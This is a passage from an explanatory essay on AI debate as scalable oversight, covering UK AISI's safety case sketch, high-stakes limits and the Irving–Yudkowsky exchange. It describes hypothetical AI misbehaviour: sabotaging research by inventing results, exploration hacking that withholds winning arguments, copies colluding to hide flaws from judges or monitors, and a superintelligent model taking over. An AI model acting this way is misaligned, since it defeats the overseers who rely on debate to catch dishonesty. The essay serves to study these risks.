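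Claiming that the plan overlooks nothing is like claiming that a program has no bugs. A critic can refute the claim with one example, but a critic's failure to find one is only weak evidence that the claim is true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the plan overlooks a serious risk, and the critic would notice such a risk 60% of the time. If the critic finds nothing, the chance of an overlooked risk falls only to 29%. A 60% detection rate is consistent with the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, in which critics endorsed between a fifth and half of the wrong solutions.

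Questions of value have no answer key, even in principle. Debaters can argue about how many power cuts each option would cause, but two well-informed ministers might still weigh those cuts differently, in which case it is unclear which verdict training should reward. Kenton and colleagues include choices between competing values among the intended uses of debate, but UK AISI excludes them from its safety case sketch.

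### A safety case that relies on debate

A *safety case* gives the reasons and evidence for believing a system will be safe in its intended use. UK AISI's sketch, by Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, is the most detailed account of what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained by debate. The sketch covers a much narrower situation than the grid.

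In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for AI research. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works for about 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. The main worry is that the model will sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

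Nobody can compare all the model's answers with the truth, so the argument uses a hypothetical examination, too large to run, in which the debaters develop every argument and counterargument and a judge rules on every branch. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this full examination would, and that the examination's answers would usually be true.

Whether they would be true depends on the quality of the human input. In practice, a model that predicts people's judgments would decide most debates. Random errors should average out over training, so the danger comes from systematic ones. The developer could test judges on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but good results there might not carry over to other subjects. The predicting model might also deliberately misrepresent people's judgments, perhaps in collusion with the model it is judging.

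Debate can match the full examination only if it has a solution to obfuscated arguments. In 2025, UK AISI was optimistic that prover-estimator debate would provide one. It expected the protocol to return no answer when an argument was too unstable, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often. Irving was more cautious in a 2026 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, saying "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He thinks any method of scalable oversight could run into it. Experiments done since the original work offer little reassurance because, as Irving wrote in a comment on prover-estimator debate, they have been too underpowered to detect the problem.

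Training also has to explore enough strategies. A model might avoid a winning argument so that training doesn't reinforce it, which is called *exploration hacking*. The sketch requires evidence that the model isn't giving up large rewards in this way, but leaves open how to get robust evidence. One idea is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward barely falls, this is some evidence that she was not holding back.

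The model's training continues once it is in use. Debates evaluate every answer and action, and the company regularly updates the model on the results, so a model that behaved well only during training would keep facing the same incentives. The final paper gets a more extensive check, in which a version of the model trained to assess papers debates it several times. The company uses the paper only if it passes every time. This check is the closest the sketch comes to accepting a proposal based on a verdict.

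Even then, the model will make some mistakes, so the setting has to tolerate them. The sketch cautiously assumes that each mistake does as much harm as possible, and argues that the model still can't make enough mistakes in one run to sabotage the research.

UK AISI concludes that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after developers have built it. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case is a tool for reducing hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies only partly to this sketch, which plans for monitoring and training while the system is in use, but it is a useful warning for the minister. A safety case for the AI system would cover the risk of dishonest advice, but the grid would need its own safety case.

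### Why a good average is not enough

The sketch uses Paul Christiano's definition of a *low-stakes* setting, in which *L* × *k* is small compared with everything at stake. Here *L* is the largest loss one decision can cause, and *k* is the number of decisions before the next round of training. If a research assistant can waste at most $1,000 of computing time per decision and the company retrains it every 100 decisions, the loss before training can respond is at most $100,000. But if closing the gas-fired power stations too early could cost $50 billion, retraining the model afterwards won't recover the money.

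The number of mistakes needed for a disaster matters as much as the harm they do. Suppose a model takes 100 actions in a run and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. If sabotage requires five bad actions, the chance of at least five in a run is about 0.3%. If one is enough, the chance is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), even though the error rate is the same.

Mistakes also may not be independent. A model that behaves perfectly in four runs out of five and takes five bad actions in the fifth has an average error rate of 1%, but it could sabotage one run in five. A guarantee about the average doesn't rule this out, and it doesn't rule out a judge who is right about 99% of questions but wrong about closing the power stations.

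Repeating the debate helps only with some errors. If a false paper has an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing five in a row is 1 in 100,000. But if it passes because of a misconception that the judge brings to every debate, it will pass all five. Requiring five passes would also reject some sound papers, since one with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all five only 77% of the time.

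UK AISI says its argument fails in high-stakes settings and offers only tentative ideas for extending it. One is that the model could generate many candidate actions and debate them before taking any. Another is that people may make fewer mistakes about the most harmful actions, in which case the remaining errors would do little damage. The second idea seems plausible for obvious dangers, but a dishonest debater would look for harmful actions that seem harmless.

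The minister may do better to approve a smaller step first, such as rebuilding one region and keeping the old power stations on standby for a few winters. A mistaken verdict would then do much less harm, and the results would provide evidence that no debater controls. This doesn't work for every part of the plan, because some problems appear only when the whole grid has changed.

### When neither debater raises the problem

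Alice and Bob may be copies of one model, and both might keep quiet about something that would lead people to reject the AI system's plan. The usual reply is that debate is zero-sum, so if Alice hides a fatal flaw, Bob can win by exposing it, and training will reward him for exposing it.

This reply holds as long as Bob sometimes tries to expose the flaw. If both copies avoid the subject, the winning argument never comes up in training and can't be reinforced. Training Bob further against a fixed Alice might lead Bob to raise the flaw, but it might not if Bob is also holding back. Rewarding the debaters for defeating each other therefore doesn't remove the need for evidence about exploration. UK AISI raises a similar concern about its data center. Even if the company resets it after each run, separate copies might coordinate without exchanging messages, because they are based on the same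 system.

Debaters can also fail to mention a problem because they don't know about it. If neither has learned that a certain type of battery fails in extreme cold, rewarding them for winning won't make them bring it up. Using a critic from another developer should help, though models trained on similar data may have similar gaps in their knowledge.

But a critic different enough to notice what the proposer overlooked may be less able to notice what the proposer is hiding. Prover-estimator debate requires the opponent to have access to whatever the proposer knows, which is why Irving said the debaters should be similar models. Using both a similar critic and a different one would partly address each problem, but would cost more.

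### When the judge lacks the concepts

A minister who has never heard of *inertia* won't ask about it. In a traditional grid, inertia comes from heavy spinning turbines, which slow the change in frequency after a power station fails. Most wind farms and batteries don't do this automatically, so a plan could have enough generating capacity for every hour of the year and still leave the grid vulnerable to sudden failures.

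The critic can explain to the minister, without teaching electrical engineering, that with half the inertia the frequency will initially fall twice as fast, so backup power has less time to respond. Engineers can simulate this. A judge therefore doesn't need to understand a concept at the start if a debater can translate it into a consequence that somebody can check.

Intuitions built from many examples are hard to translate in this way, and UK AISI suggests this may make research plans especially hard to defend by deduction. Irving told 80,000 Hours that people and models often reach an answer by intuition and then write a convincing rationalization. In a dispute over whether a construction schedule will slip, the minister may be comparing two rationalizations, and the more convincing one might support the wrong schedule.

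Unfamiliar concepts also make it easier for a dishonest debater to change a word's meaning partway through, as with "the iceberg" in the physics debates. Cross-examination can expose the switch, but it isn't part of prover-estimator debate. UK AISI hopes later protocols will combine the two.

### The better of two bad plans

If two systems each propose a plan, the winning plan may only be the less bad of the two. Irving gives an example from Go in the interview with 80,000 Hours. A model that trains only to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and then loses badly to a strong player. A proposer that has faced only weak critics could have the same problem.

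The original rules of debate partly address this problem. Debaters choose their own answers, so if a third plan is better than both, a debater should be able to win by proposing it. But this works only if a debater can find that plan. The options should also include rejecting both plans, since the critic might otherwise have to defend a bad alternative to oppose the first.

Asking whether a plan meets a fixed standard also helps. The final check in UK AISI's sketch includes questions such as whether a paper contains untrue claims. The minister could similarly ask whether the plan keeps the risk of a nationwide blackout below a stated level. Somebody still has to set that level, and the answer will depend on forecasts. Rejection is not always safe either, because the old transformers will continue to age if the minister turns down every plan that leaves some doubt.

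### Irving and Yudkowsky

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been writing about the dangers of superintelligent AI since the early 2000s. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records the 90-minute exchange at the ILIAD III conference. Yudkowsky began by saying he thought neither today's institutions nor any that closely resemble them could align superintelligence. Irving strongly disagreed.

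One of the best arguments for Yudkowsky's conclusion appears in Irving's own interview with 80,000 Hours. Suppose developers' improvised methods of oversight fail in one generation of models out of five. If the failure produces a weak model, the developers will eventually notice, fix the problem and lose only some time. If it produces a superintelligent model that takes over the world, they can't try again, so institutions that learn mainly from their mistakes are poorly suited to this problem. At that rate, the chance of avoiding such a failure for five generations is only 33% (0.8⁵).

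Irving also doubts that developers can learn enough about superintelligence from success with today's models. People can still judge much of what current models do, but this may change suddenly as models improve. He notes that people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points, while models' accuracy falls after a few exchanges. Debates between current models may therefore not show problems that would appear in longer debates between stronger ones.

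Irving is hopeful because he thinks a well-designed contest can restrain a very capable player. His example is Robert Moses, the New York official who drafted bills with clauses that gave him unexpected power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after they had passed the bills. Irving argues that the trick would have failed if an equally skilled opponent had pointed them out before the vote. Developers can also design the rules of training and inspect the models far more closely than anyone could inspect Moses.

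The example supports debate when the harm lies in a clause that legislators can understand once they see it. It supports debate less if the clause is dangerous only in combination with a thousand others, or if the opponent can't find it either. Irving's hope also depends on training having some tolerance for error, so that a model close enough to good behavior helps supervise its successors and moves them closer still. He accepts that this may be false, and he expects people to fail if alignment requires hitting a very precise target.

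The two men therefore disagree partly about how much room for error the problem leaves, and no experiment with current models has settled that. Irving is also dissatisfied with the present course, and told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down frontier AI development is now.

### The place of debate in current plans

Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution's founding statement uses debate as an example of a method that might come with an *asymptotic guarantee*, which means that, under some assumptions, the chance of unsafe behavior falls to a tolerable level given enough training and data. The researchers want to prove such a guarantee under simplified assumptions and then bring training practice as close to those assumptions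 as possible. They don't expect to prove one for real neural networks.

They also say that debate is useless if its equilibrium is safe but practical training can't reach it. Irving says debate and other forms of scalable oversight can supply a training signal as models become stronger than people, but can't by themselves show which habits of reasoning a model will learn or whether its good behavior will survive further training. Resolution therefore plans to combine scalable oversight with learning theory and research on models' *personas*, the groups of related traits that models pick up from human text. Irving's best guess is that a successful approach will use all three, but Resolution is funding several lines of research because any of them could fail.

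UK AISI based the alignment section of its 2025 research agenda on the safety case sketch. The agenda treats debate as a promising research subject, with open problems in its protocols, human input and exploration. Two of the sketch's four authors, Irving and Pfau, are now among the founders of Resolution.

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, includes debate under *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems' work. The plan adds monitoring and access controls in case training still produces a misaligned model. The debate training experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026 shows that the company is still developing the method. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave a similar rough description of the plans at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind: some training of the model's character,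 some form of scalable oversight, and a lot of monitoring.
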